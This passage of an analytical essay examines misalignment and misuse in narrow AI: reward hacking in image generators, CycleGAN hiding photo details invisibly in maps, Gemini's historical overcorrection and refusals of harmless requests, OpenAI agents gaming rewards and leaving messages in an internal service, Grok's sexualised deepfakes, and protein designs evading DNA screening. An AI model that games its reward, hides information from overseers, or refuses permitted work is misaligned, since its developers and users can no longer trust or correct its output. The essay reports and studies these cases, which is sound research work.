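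A reward for large files eventually produced nothing but noise, which is hard to compress. In another run, the team asked for a certain number of animals and again relied on LLaVA's descriptions. The model began writing the number into the picture, and one result shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA read the lettering as the count, so the score went up even though the number of animals was wrong. The team knew of no general way to prevent such failures, and for each method they picked by hand the last saved version from before the pictures deteriorated.

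### A definition and a worked example

The turtles are an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy reward while doing worse at what it was meant to measure. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give a formal definition, which they credit to Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. A proxy reward $\tilde{R}$ is hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde{R})$$

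Here $R$ is the true reward, meaning what people actually want, and the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. $J(\pi, R)$ is the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ receives, and $\arg\max$ gives the policies with the highest average proxy reward. A proxy is hackable if a model that scores best on it receives less true reward on average than the model before fine-tuning.

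The usual safeguard is to penalise the model for moving far from where it started. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi_\theta, \tilde{R}) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average proxy reward of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old one's. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model makes pictures that the old one would rarely have made. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

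$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde{R}(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

So the ideal fine-tuned model produces a picture $x$ with its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the proxy reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When $\beta$ is small, a slightly higher proxy reward multiplies a picture's probability by a large factor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator makes three kinds of bake-sale poster. Clean posters make up 50% of its output, and a text-recognition program, which serves as the proxy, gives them 0.8. Pretty posters with spelling mistakes make up 49% and score 0.3. The remaining 1% are garish posters with huge letters on a background of static, and they score a perfect 1.0. The organiser's own ratings, the true reward, are 0.9 for clean, 0.5 for misspelt and 0.1 for garish. Applying the formula gives:

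| Training | Clean | Misspelt | Garish | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Strong penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 62% | 37% | 2% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Medium penalty, $\beta = 0.2$ | 88% | 7% | 5% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Weak penalty, $\beta = 0.05$ | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

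The policy that scores best on the proxy makes only garish posters and has a true reward of 0.10, compared with 0.70 for the starting model, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is also useful up to a point, since optimizing it with a medium penalty removes most of the spelling mistakes. But a developer usually sees only the proxy column, which rises all the way down the table.

Real training rarely reaches the best possible score, and many researchers use the term "reward hacking" more loosely. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where scores rise but people judge the pictures to be worse.

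### How different rewards distort pictures

In January 2026, Hong, Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles published *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, which they call the first systematic analysis of the problem in text-to-image training. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a model that can both interpret and generate images, with four reward set-ups. They tracked each run with eight scores, including some that the model was not being trained on.

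| Reward | What it measures | What happened to the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Vivid, over-saturated colours; objects less faithful to the prompt |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds the requested things | Simple scenes centred on the objects; less variety and realism |
| ORM | Whether a multimodal language model thinks the picture matches the prompt | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |
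| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both of the above | Steadier, moderate gains; still over-saturated |

Each run mainly improved the kind of score it was trained on. Rewards for matching the prompt lowered the scores for beauty and human preference, and the preference reward lowered the scores for getting the right objects in the right places. The run trained on HPS alone collapsed shortly after 1,200 of about 3,000 planned steps.

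Under every reward, the pictures also contained structural errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training did not remove these errors, the team tested whether the reward models could detect them, since training does not discourage errors that the reward misses. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one containing such an error, and checked which one each model scored higher. Guessing would be right 0.50 of the time, with ties counting as half. HPS got 0.53. A widely used aesthetic score got 0.42, so it rated the flawed picture higher more often than the sound one. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. ImageReward, another predictor of human preference, did best among the existing models at 0.68.

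As a remedy, Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, an extra reward for pictures without such errors. The reward is the probability that an existing vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the question's wording using about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward scored 0.80 on the test pairs. The team then added it to five training set-ups on each of two sizes of Janus-Pro, and the overall score on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o to rate pictures, rose in all ten cases. Ratings for beauty often fell, probably because the colours became less exaggerated.

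Results on the same benchmark, WISE, qualify the diagnosis. Every reward-trained version of the small model, even those trained without ArtifactReward, scored higher than the starting model, so if WISE stands for the true reward, none of those runs meets the formal definition of a loss. The larger model gives a clearer case. Training on HPS alone lowered its overall score from 0.469 to 0.451 and its realism from 0.547 to 0.475, while raising its beauty rating from 0.553 to 0.653. Hong and colleagues describe reward hacking as "clear and pervasive". Their evidence shows that each reward distorts pictures in its own way, but less often that the pictures became worse overall.

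Ba and colleagues suspect that poor reward models are the most prone to this. They measured how often several reward models agreed with human choices between pictures. CLIP, a general model for matching images to text, agreed 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and the two best models about 88%. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen 7.3%, but the HPS score had fallen 2.8% and the score from HP, one of the two best models, had fallen 4.4%. At 100 steps, none of these scores had changed noticeably.

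They add a second cause, which would apply even to a fairly good reward model. Prompts differ in the highest score that an acceptable picture can reach, yet many training methods push every picture towards the same target. For some prompts, the generator can get closer to that target only by exploiting the scorer's weaknesses. They instead give each prompt its own targets, taken from the best trade-offs among sample pictures.

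### GARDO and the cost of the penalty

The garish posters in the worked example resemble the results of an experiment by He and colleagues, who trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text, using a text-recognition score as the proxy. The model trained without a penalty produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurry backgrounds when asked for a storefront with "GARDO" written on it.

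| Model | Text recognition (proxy) | HPSv3 (predicted preference) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty, 600 steps | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Ordinary KL penalty, 600 steps | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO, 600 steps | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

An ordinary KL penalty preserved picture quality but slowed the improvement in lettering. That run also left out a step that rescales rewards, and this omission recovered a little of the lost quality by itself. He and his colleagues argue that the penalty is wasteful because it constrains every picture, including those the proxy scored correctly.

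GARDO applies the penalty only to pictures that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do, typically about 10% of a batch. It also periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, so that the penalty does not keep pulling the model towards an outdated starting point. Because reward training tends to reduce variety, GARDO gives extra reward to good pictures that differ from the others made for the same prompt.

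GARDO reduces the damage without always removing it. After 1,400 steps of training on lettering, the preference score was slightly below where it began. The loss was larger in a second experiment, on complex prompts involving counting and the placement of objects. Without a penalty, the proxy score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 and HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73. With GARDO, the proxy score also reached 0.95, but HPSv3 fell only to 9.27. He and colleagues measured quality only with other automatic scores, which are proxies too. They also used two of these scores, though not HPSv3, to help decide which pictures to penalise.

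### The map that hid a photograph

Bad colours and extra limbs are at least visible. An older case shows a generator meeting its training objective in a way that nobody could see by looking. CycleGAN, a 2017 system, translated pictures from one style to another, for instance from aerial photographs to street maps and back. It consisted of two generators trained together, one that turned a photograph $x$ into a map $Fx$ and one, $G$, that turned a map $y$ into a photograph $Gy$. Part of the training loss required each round trip to return the original picture:

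$$\lVert GFx - x\rVert + \lVert FGy - y\rVert$$

The designers hoped this would make the map record what the photograph showed, with a street on the map for each street in the photograph. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the reconstructed photographs were suspiciously accurate. A pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, though the map showed that area as plain grey.

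The first generator had encoded the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, and the second had learned to decode it. Random changes of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction almost completely, as did saving the map as a JPEG. Chu and colleagues could also add a faint signal to almost any map and make the second generator output whichever photograph they chose.

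"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" says that the model learns to "cheat", but the cause was a training requirement to reconstruct each aerial photograph from the street map the model had generated. One street map fits a vast number of photographs with different roofs and trees, so a map that contains only map information can't determine the original. Training reduced the loss by making the model hide the missing details in the map. The maps looked realistic, so a person checking their quality would have passed them. Pixel values alone can therefore carry a hidden message, though only a network trained alongside the generator could read this one.

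### Gemini's overcorrection

These experiments all took place in research settings. The best-known failure in a product came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini app drew people of various races in historical scenes where this was inaccurate. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its gemini image generator struggles* (2024) mentions racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white versions of the US Founding Fathers. Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an explanation the next day.

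Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave that explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The feature was three weeks old and ran on the image model Imagen 2. Google had tuned the product to show a range of people when a user asked for football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not return a range. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

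Raghavan writes that "this wasn't what we intended", which makes this an unusually clear case of a system behaving differently from how its developer wanted. Google's correction for one unwanted tendency had produced another. It is less clear that this was reward hacking, because Raghavan doesn't describe the tuning, which may have involved a reward, selected training examples or instructions added to users' prompts. If the added instructions were the cause, the product was misaligned, but Imagen 2 itself may have drawn exactly what the modified prompts specified.

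### When people disagree about what they want

Google could point to a historical fact that its pictures got wrong. If someone asks for "a doctor" and gives no other details, no such fact settles what the doctor should look like. OpenAI tested its 2025 image generator on prompts of this kind, and besides the strong tendency to draw men, it found these shares by race when the prompt called for a single person:

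| Category | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI concludes that the newer system is less biased on all of its metrics. Those metrics reward variety. One of them is the share of prompts for which 20 attempts produce more than one race, and it rose from 52% to 85%. For gender, the same measure rose only from 35% to 46%, so for more than half the prompts, all 20 pictures still showed people of one gender. (The figures describe an earlier product, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* covers a newer one.)

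The conclusion depends on the standard used. An even split among the seven categories would put each at about 14%. By that standard, white people are still heavily over-represented, Black people are slightly over-represented, and East Asian people are further from the target than they were with DALL·E 3. Another standard could be the population of the user's country, the actual membership of the profession, or the population of the world. OpenAI says its data doesn't imply a single correct balance and that its choices may not match the make-up of any particular region. It hopes eventually to adapt the pictures to where the user lives, which would also mean choosing among these standards.

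This is a problem for defining misalignment as a gap between training and wishes, because the definition doesn't specify whose wishes count. In the formal version, two people can hold different true rewards $R$, so a new model can be better than its predecessor for one person and worse for the other. The turtle example avoids this problem because nobody who asks for six turtles wants eight. Evidence of misalignment is therefore stronger where the intention is clear. A skewed default is still good evidence that a model has absorbed a tendency nobody chose, but measurement alone can't establish how large the failure is, because that depends on a judgement about whose wishes count.

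### Whether these are only defects of quality

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still object to the word "misalignment", because it makes an ordinary defect sound like something from the literature on dangerous AI. Every product has flaws, engineers have long known that systems trained on a bad measure perform badly, and a picture of an over-coloured cow is no threat to anyone.

Several of these models were capable of better results. The larger Janus-Pro model made more realistic pictures before it was trained on HPS, so the loss of realism was not due to a lack of ability. The turtle example is less certain, because the original model may not have been able to count to six reliably. If so, the lettering made up for an ability it lacked.

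Reward hacking also tends to get worse with more training, which gives the model more opportunity to find the scorer's mistakes, whereas blurry lettering usually improves. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack, a small change to an input that causes a large error in a network's output. Kim and Sim trained a version of Stable Diffusion on a preference score and measured how abruptly that score changed when they altered a picture slightly. As the changes became more abrupt, two other preference scores fell, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This suggests that the errors were concentrated where the scorer was unreliable rather than scattered at random. Both of the other scores were automatic, so the link to human judgement is indirect.

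CycleGAN resembles agents in this respect. According to OpenAI, reward hacking also helped to drive the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' tasks were impossible or nearly so, much as CycleGAN had to reconstruct photographs from maps that could not legitimately contain the necessary detail. In both cases, requiring something the system could not do by legitimate means led to behaviour its designers had not foreseen.

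With an image generator, training finds the loophole by making small changes to the weights over thousands of pictures, whereas the agents at OpenAI searched while they were running, by trying something, reading the result and trying something else. When an image generator draws, its state contains only a prompt, a step number and a noisy picture, with no information about the scorer and no reward to collect. The reward $r(x_0, c)$ depends only on the picture and its prompt, so the model can't raise it by changing anything else in the world, unless developers tune the model on people's clicks. None of this settles whether the trained network has the wrong target as a goal.

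None of the image models made correction difficult, either. Black and colleagues returned to an earlier saved version, and Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people. By contrast, when OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that its agents had been misusing, agents soon found a new way to leave messages there.

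## The view that narrow models can do grave harm without being misaligned

A model that does exactly what its user asks can still cause great harm, because some users ask for harmful things. A low risk of misalignment is therefore not the same as a low risk. The case for worrying only about agents puts a ceiling on the chance that an image generator escapes human control, but misuse adds to the total separately:

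$$H = H_{\text{misalignment}} + H_{\text{misuse}}$$

Each $H$ is the expected harm from a model over a period such as a year. Even if the first term is close to zero, the total is still as large as the second. Reducing the first term can even increase the second, because a model that follows prompts more faithfully is more useful to forgers as well as to legitimate users.

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, argues that ability in a single area can be enough to make a model dangerous. It accepts that loss of control depends on artificial general intelligence, but argues that many other serious risks do not. An expert who wanted to build a biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological abilities, whether or not it could also write a sonnet or book a flight. Because AI systems have so far become very good at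 some things while staying poor at others, the article predicts that the first dangers to society as a whole will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

Some of its examples fit the thesis badly, such as translators who have lost work and the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, which may have played a part in several suicides. Both involve general language models, and flattery that no user requested is closer to misalignment than to misuse. These examples support the weaker claim that a system can do harm long before it matches a human at everything, not the claim that a narrow model can do grave harm while working properly. Sexualised deepfakes and biological design models are better tests of the thesis.

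### The Grok episode

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture, video or recording of a real person. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok is a general chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns X, but the harm came from its picture-editing feature, which took almost no skill to use. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, people typed requests such as "put her in a bikini" under a photograph, and Grok's account posted the deepfake in public.

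The New York Times report *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces the surge in Grok's images to 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many. Some of the women in the images were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X.

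The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of these pictures were sexual. The newspaper's separate count is useful because Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
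| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; people checked a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in underwear or swimwear |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Sampling error can't explain the gap between 41% and 65%, because a random sample of 20,000 estimates such a share to within about one percentage point. Most of the gap probably comes from the wider definition and from differences between the classifiers. The estimate for sexualised images of children is less precise. CCDH found 101 in its sample and, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains, scaled its counts up to a total of 4.6 million pictures, which gives about 23,000. With only 101 cases,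 sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither total is a count of victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine who had consented. Musk's own bikini picture, for example, would have counted. But if only one in ten of CCDH's three million pictures lacked consent, that would still be 300,000 in eleven days. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because a video takes more work than an edited photograph.

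On 3 January, Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported that Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", though a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its developer thinks. X's spokesperson put the responsibility on users, and TechSpot quotes the company as promising to treat anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content as if they had uploaded it. On 8 January X limited the feature to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. About a week later it stopped Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing, but Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still let people make sexual content in private.

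Governments responded within days. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block Grok. Zeale reports that French ministers referred X to prosecutors, India's technology ministry demanded the removal of obscene pictures and a report on compliance, and the British regulator Ofcom contacted X and xAI about their duties under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission announced an investigation focused partly on images of minors.

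The episode was misuse, because users had asked for these pictures. Someone could argue that it was also misalignment, since X said that it had zero tolerance for child sexual abuse material and a generator that produced such material was not doing what its developer claimed to want. But the generator undressed people in photographs because users told it to, and no refusal or filter stopped it. xAI had also added a "spicy mode" for sexual content the previous August, so the company had meant the system to produce at least some sexual pictures.

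### The European ban

The EU amended its AI Act in response to such tools, and the resulting ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate content without the consent of the person shown. It applies to pictures, video and sound, but does not affect lawful nudity.

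The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the three parts of the ban in the provisional deal that negotiators reached in May. First, companies may not put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content. Second, they may not market one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Third, people may not use a system to make it. The first part doesn't cover an ordinary image generator sold for making posters and holiday cards, but the second does. A company that omits the safety measures can therefore break the law even if its product has a harmless purpose and follows users' instructions.

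Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the EU's ban on nudify apps, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to go after the technology instead of scolding the platforms. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority says in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) that the rules concern a system's intended purpose and use, not the technology itself. Her reading fits the text better, since the same network could fill in a torn corner of an old photograph or remove someone's clothes, and only the second use is illegal.

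Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever limit applies. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. On the first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing apps out of their app stores, search results and services. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, says that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

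The burden of proof is also in dispute. The ban protects identifiable people, and the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz fears that this sets a high bar for victims. The researcher Silvia Semenzin would instead require whoever made or shared a picture to show that the person in it had agreed.

### What biological design models produce

A biological design model proposes molecules, most often proteins, and returns them as data. A protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as digesting food or sticking to a virus. Some models only predict the shape of a given chain, while generative ones propose chains or shapes that may never have existed.

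Several of these models work the way image generators do. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues, 2026) describes RFdiffusion, a diffusion model that generates protein backbones. A backbone is the path of the protein chain through space, without its chemical details. In the training formulas, $x_0$ is now a list of positions and orientations along the chain instead of a list of pixel values, and the network learns to recover them from noise. A separate model then proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that backbone, and a structure predictor can check the result.

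Most uses of these models are welcome. SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein, won approval in South Korea and the UK. Researchers also hope to design better antibodies and enzymes that break down plastic. Other models write whole genomes. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses do not infect people, but *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, calls the result a warning sign because it shows that a model can design something that replicates.

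### The drug-discovery exercise of 2022

The best-known demonstration of misuse involved a drug-discovery model, and Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The company used a generative model to propose new medicines, with a scoring program that marked molecules down if they were likely to be toxic. For a conference on the misuse of science, the team changed the program to favor toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical warfare agents, though the team did not make any of them.

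The generator was never misaligned. Its operators gave it one target for ordinary use and the opposite target for the exercise, and it did what they wanted both times. It was also far from a general system.

The number 40,000 is uncertain because the toxicity score was a proxy, and some of the highest scores may have come from the scorer's mistakes, as they did with image models. An unknown share of the molecules may have been harmless, unstable or impossible to make. The list did include real warfare agents, so the score had some value, but making a weapon would take much more than a list of candidates.

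### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

To make a protein from a design, a laboratory usually needs DNA that encodes it, and most laboratories order that DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies use software to check each order for similarity to known hazards. This works as long as dangerous proteins have familiar sequences. A design model can propose a protein that is shaped like a known hazard but has a quite different sequence, so the software may miss it.

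In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available design software to rewrite proteins of concern, then checked whether DNA companies' screening tools caught the rewritten versions. The study covered more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and thousands of them got through the screening.

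Wittmann and colleagues then worked with the makers of the screening tools to improve them. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the variants that the team considered most dangerous. The remaining 3% matter because someone with many designs needs only one that passes screening and works. But the whole study took place on computers, so it did not show that anyone could have got a working toxin through, and nobody knows how many of the variants would have kept their harmful function.

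### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the fullest assessment of these tools so far, the Global Risk Index, in September 2025. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the researchers defined eight categories, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments, and found 1,131 tools in 76 countries. They selected 57 of the most advanced for close study and scored each on abilities that could aid misuse, and on how mature and available it was. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), puts the initial count at 1,107.

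RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 tools red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for closer review case by case. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Anyone can copy those eight, so they can't be withdrawn. RAND is now building an observatory to keep the ratings current.

A red rating describes what a tool could contribute to an attack, not how likely an attack is. Researchers disagree about that likelihood. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites earlier work by Peppin and colleagues, who judged that current biological tools, though highly capable, were unlikely to raise the real-world risk. They also noted that there are few good models of that risk, so the low estimate is uncertain.

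### The steps that still need people and laboratories

Brackmann and colleagues state that protein design software poses no risk by itself, because a risk arises only once someone produces the protein. Someone has to obtain the DNA, get living cells or a cell-free system to make the protein, purify it, and test whether it does what the model predicted. These steps have not become fast and cheap as design has, and production at any scale is slow and costly. Designing a protein with a chosen function also remains much harder than designing one with a chosen shape, so many candidates fail.

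Even the computer stage requires training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, lists the skills a user needs: choosing the right tool, preparing its inputs, often writing custom scripts, and interpreting technical output. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and understood little of the results.

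The same article reports a trial in which the non-profit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks. Some novices could use a leading language model from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. The trial tested chatbots, not design models, and newer chatbots may help more. A later analysis of the transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, so lack of practical skill wasn't the only obstacle. Still, more than nine in ten novices failed with or without the model, so a good design would be of little use to most of them.

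An expert faces fewer of these obstacles. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and the article gives the example of a disgruntled virologist. Such experts are rare and seldom want to kill anyone. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely uncommon.

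### Why the domain of the output matters more than generality

| | Sexualised deepfakes | Misuse of biological design models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | Up to about three million sexual images from one product in eleven days, many probably without consent | No known attack |
| Worst case | Lasting harm to very many individuals | A pandemic |
| Reversibility | A site can delete a post, but copies survive | Nobody can recall a spreading disease |
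| Skill the user needs | One typed sentence | Biology, computing and laboratory work |
| Steps between output and harm | Almost none | Synthesis, testing, production and release |

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, writes that an engineered pathogen could do as much damage as COVID-19 or far more. Its scenario assumes a sophisticated attacker, who would also have to produce and release the pathogen. The deepfake harm has already happened and did not require an expert.

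Deleting the pictures was difficult. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, a week after the first restrictions, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on X. Even where X had removed the post, anyone with the direct address could open the image. A victim can at least hope to get most copies taken down. Vaccines and quarantine may limit the spread of a contagious disease, but they cannot reverse the deaths it has already caused.

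Multiplying probability by scale can't reliably show which danger is greater, because nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of a large biological attack. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks to learn from. With invented numbers, a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 10 million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, which would be a serious problem even if no attack ever occurred in our lifetimes. Changing that probability by a factor of 100 would change the expected deaths by the same factor.

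Whatever the probability, the comparison supports the more modest conclusion that a model's danger in the wrong hands depends heavily on the domain of its output, and that its generality is a poor guide to that danger. RFdiffusion is much narrower than a text-to-image model, which can draw nearly anything. Both learn by the same method, and neither makes plans or takes actions such as shopping or sending email. Yet the worst misuse of protein design is far graver than a fake photograph, because proteins, unlike pictures, act directly on the body. A model that generates wallpaper patterns could use the same mathematics without causing concern.

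European rules based on a model's generality can cover a large image model but not a protein model of the same size. The Commission's criterion for general-purpose models covers those that generate language, images or video, but *The Case for ESM3* points out that leading biological models, including AlphaFold and RFdiffusion, do not work with human language at all. The ban on sexual deepfakes is instead based on the content of the output, and applies to both narrow and general systems.

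The amount of harm also depends on how many people can reach a model and how much effort they need to use it. Undressing apps have existed since about 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and their output belonged to the same domain as Grok's. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, says that these earlier tools never had Grok's ease of use or its place inside a large platform. Biological design models are open to many people but take a lot of effort to use, and if software removed most of that effort, the table above would look considerably worse.

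### Different remedies for misuse and misalignment

People who think of alignment as a separate problem can accept all of this and still object to calling it an alignment concern, because the remedies differ. Misuse mostly calls for limits on access, filters and law, while misalignment mostly calls for changes in training. Training Grok to match prompts more closely would have made the episode worse. Suspending accounts would not have corrected Gemini's racially diverse German soldiers, since the users hadn't asked for them.

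X responded to misuse in quick succession with threats against users, a paywall and then a filter, and the EU legislated as well. The filter could work because software can usually tell whether a picture shows a person in a bikini. Judging a protein design is much harder. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that content filters suit biology badly because nobody can yet reliably predict from a design what the molecule will do. It proposes checking the user as well, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Universities and other research institutions would vouch for their own scientists and take responsibility for vetting them.

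Such checks come too late for a tool that is already open source, and some attackers would pass them anyway. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report of August 2026 that proposes nine overlapping measures. RAND expects limits on information and materials to stop individuals with few resources, but not states, which it thinks governments must deter by other means. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is attractive because a design from an open-source model still has to be made into a molecule. Early in 2026 no American law required companies to screen those orders. *Science* reported that by November the government had imposed new rules, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations.

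Remedies for misuse and misalignment overlap somewhat, because developers can also train against misuse. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of language models' training data. Brackmann and colleagues list "unlearning", the removal of harmful knowledge from a finished model. These methods remove an ability, whereas training against misalignment changes what a model does with the abilities it keeps. Training a model to refuse certain requests falls somewhere between the two, since the model keeps the ability but doesn't use it for some people.

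Some safeguards don't depend on the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The Frontier Model Forum treats malicious people and agents that slip out of human control as separate threats, and recommends screening DNA orders as part of the defence. Companies that screen orders check the DNA sequence, so they can stop a dangerous order whether a person or an agent placed it.

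## The view that narrow systems do not stay narrow or separate

Developers can extend an image generator that only returns pictures, for instance by having software check its drafts or publish whatever it produces. People who hold this view expect competition to push developers to make such extensions, so they regard the safety of narrow tools as temporary. The debate behind this view began in 2012 and at first concerned route planners and superintelligent machines, with little mention of pictures.

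### Karnofsky's proposal and the first replies

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was considering whether to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which worked on risks from advanced AI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that the institute had neglected a safer design, and he used Google Maps as his model. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent share the same first step:

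$$A^* = \arg\max_A \hat{P}(A \mid D)$$

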